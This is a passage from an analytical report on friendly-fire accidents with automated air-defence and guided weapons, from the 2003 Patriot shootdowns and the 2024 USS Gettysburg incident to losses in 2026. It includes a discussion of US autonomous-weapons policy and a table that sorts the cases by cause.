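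Before the 2006 operational test of these changes, the test unit finished its scheduled training without reaching the required standard. During the test, crews again attacked simulated friendly aircraft in circumstances much like those of 2003. Hawley describes such errors as "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to the Army nevertheless mostly left out the problems with human performance. By 2007 the Army had started to revise its training to develop judgement, a change Hawley calls a tentative first step.

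The test casts doubt on any claim that the Army solved the problem within a few years. It also casts doubt on the idea that a wider view of the airspace is enough by itself, but the unit was poorly prepared, so it is hard to tell how well the new centre would have worked with competent crews.

The British fixes were more modest and perhaps more dependable. The head of the air force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits display every kind of IFF failure. With either change, aircrew would learn that their transponder had failed while they could still respond, though transponders would be no more reliable.

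### The cost of waiting

Operators with more control need more time to decide, and they may not have it. A ballistic missile falling at 1,200 metres per second covers 12 kilometres in ten seconds. Failing to intercept a missile can also kill people. In 1991, a clock error prevented a Patriot battery from engaging a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, but in 2003 Iraqi ballistic missiles did no damage to Coalition forces.

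A simple model shows how strong this objection is. Let $p$ be the probability that a track is a real missile, $L_m$ the expected loss if the crew lets a real missile through, and $L_f$ the loss if the crew shoots down a friend. If the crew must fire now or never, firing causes the smaller expected loss when

$$p > \frac{L_f}{L_f + L_m}.$$

Suppose a missile that gets through would kill ten people on average, and a friendly jet carries two. Firing then reduces expected deaths if the probability that the track is a missile is above $2/12$, or about 17 per cent, so a crew that thought a track was probably friendly might still be right to fire. Over the whole war, nine of the 11 tracks (82 per cent) that American Patriots engaged were missiles, so a general policy of firing was easy to defend.

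But if the British figure of a minute is right, the crew that shot down ZG710 could have waited for part of that minute before deciding whether to fire, and the computer would probably have changed the label. In such a case, a short delay does little harm and gives the crew more information. The objection is much stronger when a ballistic missile is seconds from its last chance of interception, or when dozens of missiles arrive together.

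Checking a track against a second sensor can also reduce mistakes, and it need not take long if the data links exist. Other sensors observed eight of the nine interceptions well enough for the Board to count them as successes. Real missiles were therefore visible to more than one system, and a track that only one Patriot detected deserved suspicion. However, the Board probably collected those observations afterwards, while a battery would have needed them within seconds.

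Commanders could also run Patriot automatically under heavy attack and manually when many friendly aircraft are flying. Someone would then have to choose the right mode in advance, which was the difficulty for the captain of USS *Stark*. The Board expected missiles and enemy aircraft to attack at the same time in future wars, when neither mode would be clearly right. It still recommended more operator control.

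### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. Like the ICRC, the directive calls a weapon autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself. Patriot does this in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. However, the current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also covers semi-autonomous functions.

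The directive aims in part to prevent what it calls unintended engagements. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 definition, which covers damage to things that "human operators did not intend to be the targets" of American operations. Both shootdowns of 2003 meet this definition. The 2012 text lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes, a phrase broad enough to cover a friendly jet descending like a missile.

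The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The Tornado case supports that criticism. The Patriot crew had about a minute, a working Mode 4 interrogator and the authority to hold fire, so a human formally judged the attack, but the crew had little basis for disagreeing with the computer. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made the general point when she told members of Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

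The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor contains the phrase "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 update. The directive requires a demanding review by senior officials, with some exemptions. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and other occupied sites against sudden or massed attacks, which probably includes much of what Patriot does in automatic mode. People often assume the policy requires a human in the loop, and a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with a policy that defines weapons able to attack without one.

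Earlier tests had revealed the misclassifications, so stricter testing alone would not have prevented the 2003 shootdowns. The Army needed to act on the results. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would address part of this problem. As Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would write the directive's review process into law and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Liang considered its passage uncertain.

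The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports the regular reviews because AI is changing quickly, and argues that the definition should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire. He first asked how the new text would prevent such attacks on American troops, including attacks that follow a recommendation from AI software (Gallego 2026).

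The deadline passed on 3 September. Two weeks later, Oliverio was still citing the 2023 version as the Pentagon's policy. No replacement seems to have been made public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

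## Air-defence errors from 2020 to 2026

The reviews of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns recommended identification equipment that worked, a shared picture of the airspace, and operators who actually decided whether to fire. In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* nominally had all three: the newer Mode 5 IFF, two networks for sharing tracks, and a captain who decided whether to fire. It still shot down an American fighter that was coming in to land, and nearly hit a second.

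### Two Iranian accidents in 2020

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752. The airliner had taken off minutes earlier, and all 176 people aboard died. The mistake was closely related to self-targeting, although the airliner did not belong to any military.

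Iran's Civil Aviation Organization concluded in its final report of March 2021 that the crew had moved their mobile launcher and then failed to realign its radar with north. Every direction on the display was therefore wrong by about 105 degrees:

$$\theta_\text{display} = \theta_\text{true} + 105^\circ.$$

Because the launcher was misaligned, an airliner climbing away from Tehran on a course of 310 degrees (roughly north-west) would appear to be flying at 55 degrees (roughly north-east). To the operator, it looked like something approaching Tehran from the south-west. The misalignment misled only the operator, who had to judge what the object was. It did not affect the missiles' aim, because the launcher carried its own radar and steered them by directions relative to itself.

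According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to report the target, his message did not get through, and he fired without the permission he needed. If that is right, the attack was both a sensor error and a supervision lapse, since either a correctly aligned radar or a superior who knew what had just taken off would probably have prevented it. The account comes from the state whose forces fired, and Canada's government considered it superficial. However, a Canadian team that published its own examination in June 2021 found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack.

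Four months after PS752, an Iranian warship accidentally hit the support ship *Konarak* with a missile during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) gives the toll as 19 sailors killed and 15 injured. Iranian state television reported at the time that *Konarak* had taken a practice target to its position and had not moved far enough away from it. The missile may have locked on to the wrong echo, as the Harpoon that hit the *Jag Vivek* did, or the crew may have aimed at the wrong ship. Iran does not seem to have disclosed what the missile was homing on, so the cause remains unclear.

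### Two jets on their way home

The cruiser *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts, which were in the Red Sea fighting Houthi forces. On the evening of 21 December 2024 the group launched its first strike on Yemen, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, an American official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*).

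*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), by an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs a timeline from the Navy's redacted investigation report. According to this timeline, the strike aircraft were all back aboard by about 22:00 GMT. Two F/A-18Fs that had been refuelling other aircraft were among the few still flying. At 23:23 GMT, in the early hours of 22 December over the Red Sea, *Gettysburg* detected two incoming tracks. Within about two minutes it fired an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile at the first, and about 40 seconds later it fired another at the second.

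The leading jet was at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. They saw the launch and assumed that the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. The crew of the second jet, five nautical miles behind, lit their afterburners and watched the missile's motor burn out. They estimated that the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as 100 feet, which is consistent with the crew's estimate because the jet is about 60 feet long.

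The SM-2 has a semi-active seeker, so the ship's radar beam guides it to the target. Nothing suggests that either missile strayed from the aircraft the crew had selected. The error happened earlier, when people aboard *Gettysburg* mistook two friendly jets for enemy cruise missiles.

### How the cruiser lost track of her friends

An Aegis cruiser can recognise friendly aircraft in several ways. A Navy fighter answers IFF queries and broadcasts its position and identity over Link 16, a radio data network. Another network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. All three systems were in poor condition.

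The IFF had been failing for at least a week. Shukla reports that the watch officer's log showed an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day, when there should have been none. The system failed and was reset five more times in the last five hours, and nobody reported this up the chain of command. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the symptoms: old replies stayed on the screen, some new ones never appeared, and others did not match the cooperative network's tracks. Link 16 had also been dropping out for weeks, and according to Air Force Times it was down for about three hours that evening.

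Then, to protect the ship's helicopter as it came in to land, the crew reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead might have provided the missing coverage, but its radar was faulty too.

After even a short break in radar coverage, the computer may start a new track for an aircraft, without the identity that operators had attached to the old one. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, thinks this happened here. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that at least one operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. After the radar found the jet again, someone labelled it a "vampire", the code word for an incoming missile. This would explain how a ship could identify an aircraft correctly and then shoot at it. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and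 was writing in February 2025, months before the Navy released its findings, so his details carry less weight than the investigators'.

A new watch had also just taken over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew controls the ship in combat. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

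### What a missing reply was worth

Investigators blamed the error partly on the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

Let $s$ be the chance that a friendly aircraft shows no valid reply on the screen. An enemy missile never shows one. If the odds that a track is a missile are $o$ before the query, then after a query with no reply they are

$$\frac{o}{s}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crew starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the track is a missile. If they believe that only one friend in a hundred fails to show a reply, a blank result raises the odds to 100 to 9, or about 92 per cent. If they know that half of all friendly replies are going missing, the same result raises the odds only to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Knowing how often their equipment missed friendly replies would have given the crew reason to doubt that the track was a missile, even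 without a better reading.

The second jet's missing transponder reply added even less evidence of an attack, because a fault aboard the cruiser could hide both jets' replies at once. A second unknown track behind the first was therefore hardly any further evidence. If the only cause were independent transponder failures, each occurring one time in a hundred, both replies would be missing only once in 10,000 times.

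Shared faults may also have defeated the last automatic safeguard. Eyer writes that the missile system sends a Mode 5 query before every shot and will not fire if it receives a friendly reply. The safeguard depends on those replies getting through, and in his account they had to pass through a command program with faults that the Navy's engineers had not disclosed to the ship. The same program also held up the jets' Link 16 identity messages and operators' reports about radar emissions. If these three checks were independent and each failed one time in ten, they would all fail together once in a thousand times, but because they depended on the same program, they could all fail whenever it did. Eyer also passes on a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all. If so, part of the fault lay outside the cruiser.

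The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 knew it had no data links, while *Gettysburg*'s crew had links that worked some of the time. Unreliable links may have been more dangerous, because people who expect friendly aircraft to be identified on the screen will be more confident that an unidentified one isn't friendly.

### The captain and the faulty picture

Like a target criterion, a person who sees only what the system displays cannot tell a friend from a missile if they look identical on the screen. On this view, the captain's approval of the shot added very little protection, and it would be unfair to expect more of him.

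The Navy's investigators disagreed with the last part. They found the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain, and cited "multiple data points" that marked the jets as friendly. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes another finding that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack.

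Some of that information was probably on the cruiser's own screens. The first jet was flying at 300 knots and 2,000 feet, whereas an anti-ship missile like the Harpoon flies at nearly 600 knots, usually just above the waves. Some of the missiles the Houthis use may well be slower, so speed alone would not have been enough to identify the jet. But a slow, fairly high track descending towards an aircraft carrier looks very much like an aircraft about to land.

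Other people had the best information. The carrier's approach controllers had heard from the first jet. Eyer writes that an operator on *Gettysburg* had recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act.

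A person in charge can therefore help even when the system's picture is wrong, but only by getting information from another source. Asking the carrier by voice would have bypassed the IFF, Link 16 and the command program. Waiting ten seconds for an answer would also have given up little distance, since even a missile flying at 600 knots covers less than two nautical miles in that time.

*Gettysburg*'s isolation from the rest of the group mattered for the same reason. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group, and before the deployment a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The ship's officers did not help plan the strike, and Shukla writes that the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defending fighters or the distances at which ships and aircraft would hand over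 responsibility. The captain was surprised to learn that evening that some of the strike jets had joined the air defence. Knowing exactly which aircraft were due back, and when, would have given him evidence about the two tracks without relying on any of the faulty equipment.

The captain has a reasonable defence. The group had been under attack that night, he had a minute or two to decide, and his crew were telling him that cruise missiles were coming in. Eyer describes the rule in force as an instruction to shoot anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is the traditional presumption for ships guarding a carrier. But that presumption depends on reliable means of identifying friends, and the people who could have told him that those means were failing had not.

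### Five minutes without an order

The strike group used "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts on his own judgement unless a superior forbids it. The admiral's staff on *Truman* were therefore in much the same position as a human "on the loop" of an automatic weapon.

At 23:25, according to Air Force Times, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the ships had been treating as an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer running the watch on *Truman* gave no order to hold or cease fire. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

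The five-minute delay was a serious failing, but most of it made no difference to the two jets. The cruiser fired its second missile about 40 seconds after the first, so an order had to reach it within that time to prevent the second shot. The investigators thought that the admiral should have managed this. That was a lot to expect of anyone who began to suspect a mistake only when the first missile was launched, but it was more reasonable for a staff that had been following the tracks since the cruiser detected them. The rest of the delay mainly endangered a third friendly jet, which *Gettysburg* also tracked but did not fire at.

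Scharre and Horowitz expected the supervisors of a fast weapon to prevent at least its second mistaken attack. In the *Truman* incident the supervisors did not, although people had to decide on that attack too. The second crew probably survived because of their own manoeuvre and some luck, but The Washington Times reports that the missile deactivated before impact.

### Blame and software

The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. Captain Justin Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times and Eyer say his tour ended normally. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded American naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

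U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not speak up firmly enough to correct a mistake. It does not mention the IFF or any software. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but describes the IFF and radar malfunctions a few paragraphs later.

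That emphasis is hard to reconcile with what the Navy did next. Senior officers told reporters that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the Aegis system. They said the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet and the software repairs were still going on. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. Both kinds of remedy seem right, because the attack passes the counterfactual test for both a sensor error and a supervision lapse. Either working IFF or an informed and attentive captain would have prevented it.

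It is less clear that a tighter criterion would have been better. A rule to fire on unidentified objects only if they also flew like cruise missiles might have spared the two jets. But the Houthis were also sending slow drones, and a crew that ignored slow unknown tracks would have let some through.

A modest change would make IFF failures visible to the people who rely on it. After the loss of the Tornado, the British wanted cockpits to warn crews when a transponder stopped working. Ships need a similar warning for their interrogators, so that when an aircraft doesn't reply, the screen also shows whether the equipment has been failing. *Gettysburg*'s crew had recorded five failures that night in a logbook.

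### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On the morning of 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait. CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six airmen ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

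Within days, press reports pointed to a fighter rather than the ground-based missile batteries that "air defences" suggests. If they are right, the Patriots of 2003 are a less obvious comparison. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays journalist Lara Seligman's report, based on three people familiar with the first accounts, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* gives much the same account, citing another magazine's sources, but notes that CENTCOM had not confirmed it.

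Binnie (2026) reports in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that three men with their faces hidden said on Iranian state television in June that they had flown two F-5 fighters to attack an American camp in Kuwait, and that the confusion led a Kuwaiti pilot to shoot at the F-15Es. CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft gives the claim some support, but the dates agree only in Washington time. The men placed their raid on the second day of the war, 1 March, and the F-15Es went down at 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait, when it was still the evening of 1 March in Washington.

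If a Kuwaiti pilot did choose the three jets as targets, then a person misidentified them, and the case is not evidence about automation. The missiles steered themselves, but apparently toward the targets the pilot had chosen. The pilot may also have relied on a ground controller's screen or on an IFF query that brought no reply, in which case faulty equipment would be part of the cause. No investigation has publicly established any of this, so the three losses cannot yet be classified.

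### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected and was soon safe. Iranian officials said another American aircraft had hit the jet. Two days later CENTCOM largely agreed, attributing the loss in a preliminary assessment to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

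*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) cites an unnamed American official who confirmed that American forces had fired on the F-16. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes CENTCOM's statement, which does not identify the type of aircraft that fired or its weapon. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly before it went down. The full investigation is still under way.

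Abraham counts four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in this war. These losses come from only two incidents, and one pilot may have caused three of them. They are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen, and they do not yet show whether automated weapons cause them.

On the day of CENTCOM's statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term is less precise than it sounds, because it could describe a pilot who mistook the F-16 for an enemy, a computer that mislabelled it, or a missile that switched from a drone to the jet, and each error would need a different remedy.

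## Sorting the cases by cause

The table covers every case from *Huáscar* in 1879 to the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026. It includes cases in which the weapon hit a neutral, missed, or may have played no part in the loss, because leaving them out would make the record look tidier than it is.

The counterfactual test often identifies several changes that would have prevented an attack, but it doesn't rank them. This report therefore treats the first link that failed as the main cause, checking them in this order: measurement, criterion, steering or firing, and human check. Other links are contributing causes if changing them would probably have prevented the attack, and the doubtful ones are marked "possibly".

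Evidence is strong if investigators or witnesses established both what happened and why. It is medium if the event is fairly certain but the cause rests on inference or a single account, and weak if either is mostly conjecture.

| Year | Weapon | Target criterion | What it hit | Main cause | Contributing causes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | Lay torpedo | None; an operator steered | Nothing; nearly *Huáscar* | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
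| 1942 | British torpedo | None; set course | *Trinidad* | Control fault | None known | Medium |
| c. 1943 | Mark 24 torpedo | Propeller noise | Nothing; chased a fishing boat (neutral) | Specification error | None known | Medium |
| 1943–45 | Mark 24 torpedo | Propeller noise | Nothing; chased *Biter* | Specification error | None known | Medium |
| 1943–44 | T5 torpedo | Loudest propeller | Possibly U-972 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
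| 1944 | T5 torpedo | Loudest propeller | Probably not U-377 | Probably depth charges | None | Weak |
| 1944 | Torpedo, type unknown | None; set course | *Tullibee* | Control fault | Possibly specification error (no cut-out) | Medium |
| 1944 | T5 torpedo | Loudest propeller | Nothing; nearly U-862 | Specification error or control fault | Unknown | Weak |
| 1944 | Mark 18 torpedo | None; set course | *Tang* | Control fault | Possibly specification error (no cut-out) | Strong |
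| 1944 | Torpedo, type unknown | Unknown | Possibly *Growler* | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| 1972 | Shrike missile | Radar signal in its band | *Worden* | Specification error | Supervision lapse | Medium |
| 1980s | Sergeant York gun | Radar echo | Nothing; aimed at guests and a fan | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| 1987 | RM-15M target missile | Radar echo, if homing | *Musson* | Specification error or control fault | Unknown | Medium |
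| 1988 | Harpoon missile | Radar echo in search area | *Jag Vivek* (neutral) | Specification error | Supervision lapse | Strong |
| 1989 | Phalanx gun | Fast approaching object | *Iwo Jima*, near the line of fire | Specification error | Supervision lapse | Medium |
| 1991 | HARM missile | Radar signal labelled "AAA" | B-52 | Specification error | Supervision lapse | Medium |
| 1991 | Phalanx gun | Fast approaching object | *Missouri*, behind chaff | Specification error | Possibly sensor error | Medium |
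| 1996 | Phalanx gun | Fast approaching object | A-6 | Specification error | Supervision lapse | Strong |
| 2001 | Guided bomb | Set coordinates | US soldiers near Mazar-e-Sharif | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| 2001 | JDAM bomb | Set coordinates | US and Afghan troops near Kandahar | Specification error | Supervision lapse | Medium |
| 2003 | Patriot missile | Anti-radiation missile's path, no IFF reply | Tornado | Sensor error | Specification error, supervision lapse | Strong |
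| 2003 | HARM missile | Radar signal | Patriot battery | Sensor error or supervision lapse | Unknown | Weak |
| 2003 | Patriot missile | Ballistic missile's track | F/A-18 | Sensor error | Supervision lapse | Medium |
| 2007 | Oerlikon gun | None; crew aimed by hand | South African gun crews | Control fault | Possibly missing end-stops | Medium |
| 2020 | Air-defence missiles | Operator's reading of a track | Flight PS752 (civilian) | Sensor error | Supervision lapse | Medium |
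| 2020 | Iranian naval missile | Unknown | *Konarak* | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| 2024 | SM-2 missiles | Crew's reading of unidentified tracks | F/A-18F; nearly a second | Sensor error | Supervision lapse | Strong |
| 2026 | Apparently a fighter's missiles | Apparently a pilot's choice | Three F-15Es | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| 2026 | Unknown, from a US aircraft | Unknown | F-16 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |

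### What the counts depend on

The main cause is at least probable in 17 of the 29 cases. Nine of these are specification errors, four are sensor errors and four are control faults. Another three cases have two candidate causes each, and the remaining nine can't be classified.

Ten of the 17 cases have mixed causes, and all ten include a supervision lapse. Such lapses are very easy to find with this test, because an informed person with enough time could prevent nearly any attack, so the pattern is weaker evidence of poor supervision than it seems. The seven single-cause cases are the four control faults, *Biter*, the fishing boat and *Missouri*.

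All four sensor errors date from 2003 or later and involved air-defence crews reading a screen. Older weapons mostly had no identification equipment that could fail. A false reading is also hard to prove without recorded data, which nobody had for a torpedo in 1944.

Six of the 17 cases would change class under a different reading. *Missouri* becomes a sensor error if *Jarrett*'s radar misjudged the speed of the chaff. If the battery explanation for Kandahar is wrong, that case becomes a control fault (the bomb's fins jammed) or a sensor error (it lost its satellite signal). The Tornado and the F/A-18F become specification errors if the real mistake was to treat a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy. *Tang* and *Tullibee* also become specification errors if a torpedo without a cut-out counts as badly specified. Depending on which readings are right, specification errors account for 7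 to 13 of the 17 cases.

The lead also disappears if we count only the cases with strong evidence: two specification errors (*Jag Vivek* and the A-6), two sensor errors and one control fault.

The rule for choosing the main cause affects the sorting even more than the disputed facts do. It picks the first failure in each chain of events. If it picked the last, all ten mixed cases would be classified as supervision lapses.

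### Writing the criterion afterwards

After any accident, someone can write a criterion that would have excluded it. For example, the rule "never attack *Worden*" would have protected *Worden*. If that were enough to make an accident a specification error, every accident would count as one, and the label would not help explain why any of them happened.

Software engineers have had this argument about "requirements", their word for what a program is supposed to do. Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, warn against using bad requirements as a "catch-all" cause. They describe a kind of hindsight bias in which people assume that engineers would have fixed a problem if they had known about it, and conclude that somebody must have missed a requirement. They compare two surveys of software bugs, one of which classed 24 per cent as requirements problems and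 the other 8 per cent. They attribute the gap to the classification schemes, since the first survey had nine broad categories and the second had several dozen. The table above has only four kinds of cause, so its count of nine specification errors may be too high.

One example is an airliner engine that shut down in flight in 2002. Its controller had two channels, either of which could have kept the engine running, but both failed. One stopped because of how its designers had filled unused memory, which is easy to call a requirements error, but the other had cracked solder joints.

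The definition already excludes some accidents. *Tang*'s last torpedo veered off its set course, and the Patriot that shot down the F/A-18 was probably following a false track.

The rest of the answer is to ask what people could have known and afforded beforehand. A precaution was worth taking if

$$pL > c,$$

where $L$ is the harm from attacking a friend and $c$ is the cost of the precaution, including any enemies it would let through. The important term is $p$, the chance of such an attack as a careful engineer could have estimated it at the time. Hindsight replaces $p$ with 1, and then almost any precaution looks worthwhile.

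Kandahar passes this test easily, because the receiver's makers knew what it would display after a restart and could easily have added a clear label. The 1996 exercise also passes, because its organisers knew that a friendly jet would meet the gun's criterion. *Missouri* fails, because keeping *Jarrett*'s gun silent could have let a real missile through. *Worden* probably fails too, at least as a criticism of the missile's designers, given the limits of small seekers in 1972.

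*Tang*'s torpedoes had no cut-out to stop them if they circled back, and the Navy had reason to fit one. Amusing Planet (2019) counts at least thirty documented circular runs by American submarines' torpedoes during the war, two of them fatal. The article gets the date of *Tullibee*'s loss wrong, so its figure needs some caution, but even a third of that number would have made the danger plain. This record strengthens the case against the Navy for omitting the cut-out, but the accident is still a control fault.

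### Criteria that fit the sensor

The counterfactual test separates a bad criterion from a limited sensor, though the distinction may seem artificial because designers choose criteria that their sensors can measure. The test is whether flawless equipment of the same kind would have prevented the attack. Such equipment would have saved the Tornado but not *Worden*.

The objection does show that the choice of sensor is part of the specification. The loss of the A-6 can be called a specification error because, once the designers had decided what the gun would measure, no number would have worked, however carefully they chose it.

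The nine specification errors need different remedies. Data that somebody already had might have spared the B-52, the *Jag Vivek* and the troops at Kandahar. Protecting *Worden*, *Iwo Jima*, *Missouri* and the A-6 would have required either a new measurement or more distance from the weapon.

The boundary between equipment failure and specification error is unclear only for IFF. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, but a different rule for aircraft that don't reply might have saved it too, so the case shouldn't be forced into one class.

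### What a supervision lapse can hide

The people supervising a weapon depend on the screens, training and time that others have given them, so blaming the operator can hide a fault in the design. *Engineering a Safer World*, by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that the less people know about an accident, the more likely they are to attribute it to the operator. Investigators work backwards through a chain of events, and a person's action is a convenient place to stop. A flawed screen is easier to miss because it is a condition rather than an event in that chain.

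In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding recounts that an engineer at the contractor RCA had argued years earlier for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators in combat had to compare altitude readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. The 153-page official investigation refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Ding thinks this is because military operators usually staff these inquiries and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials.

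This objection is largely right. "Supervision lapse" in the table means that a better-informed person could have stopped the attack at that point, not that the person there was at fault. In three of the ten mixed cases (the A-6, PS752 and *Gettysburg*), someone on the spot apparently broke a rule, acted too early or overlooked available information. In the other seven, the people there lacked the knowledge they needed because it was held elsewhere or nobody had taught it to them.

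Relabeling all ten as specification errors would go too far. It would require a specification as broad as the one in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised. McCarthy treats the whole effort to protect friendly aircraft from missile batteries as one system and writes requirements for all of it. For example, air and ground forces must coordinate their movements, and crews need a second way to identify an aircraft if the first one fails. This is a good way to find improvements, but if every missing order or lesson is a flaw in the specification, almost every accident is a specification error and the term becomes another catch-all. It seems better to reserve "specification error" for errors in what someone built into the weapon or told it to attack.

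### Normal accidents

The four causes describe where an attack went wrong. Several theories try to explain why such failures keep happening, and they predict different things.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads before people can respond. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen. His theory predicts that small failures will combine in surprising ways and that extra safety devices will sometimes make things worse. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of a Michigan reactor where, in 1966,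 a piece of metal that engineers had installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons and adds an argument about scale. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a weapon that circles in search of radars, can stay up for more than two and a half hours, so the same seeker fault would give it far more chances to find a friendly radar. A drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out. If thousands of weapons share one flaw, they can all fail together, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, doubts in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that pairing people with machines solves this, because automation can add to operators'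 work while leaving them less aware of what the machine is doing.

No case in the table looks like the mass fratricide Scharre describes. That is weak evidence against him, since most of these weapons could attack only once. The *Gettysburg* case comes closest, because one set of faults aboard the cruiser hid both jets.

The 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18 best fits Perrow's account. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept its Patriots on standby. According to Scharre, a crew saw a ballistic missile track on the screen and switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for it, not realising that in automatic mode this would make it fire. Ding traces the false track to neighbouring Patriot radars following the same aircraft.

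But accidents alone don't support the theory. If each exposure carries a chance $q$ of an accident, the chance of at least one in $n$ independent exposures is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

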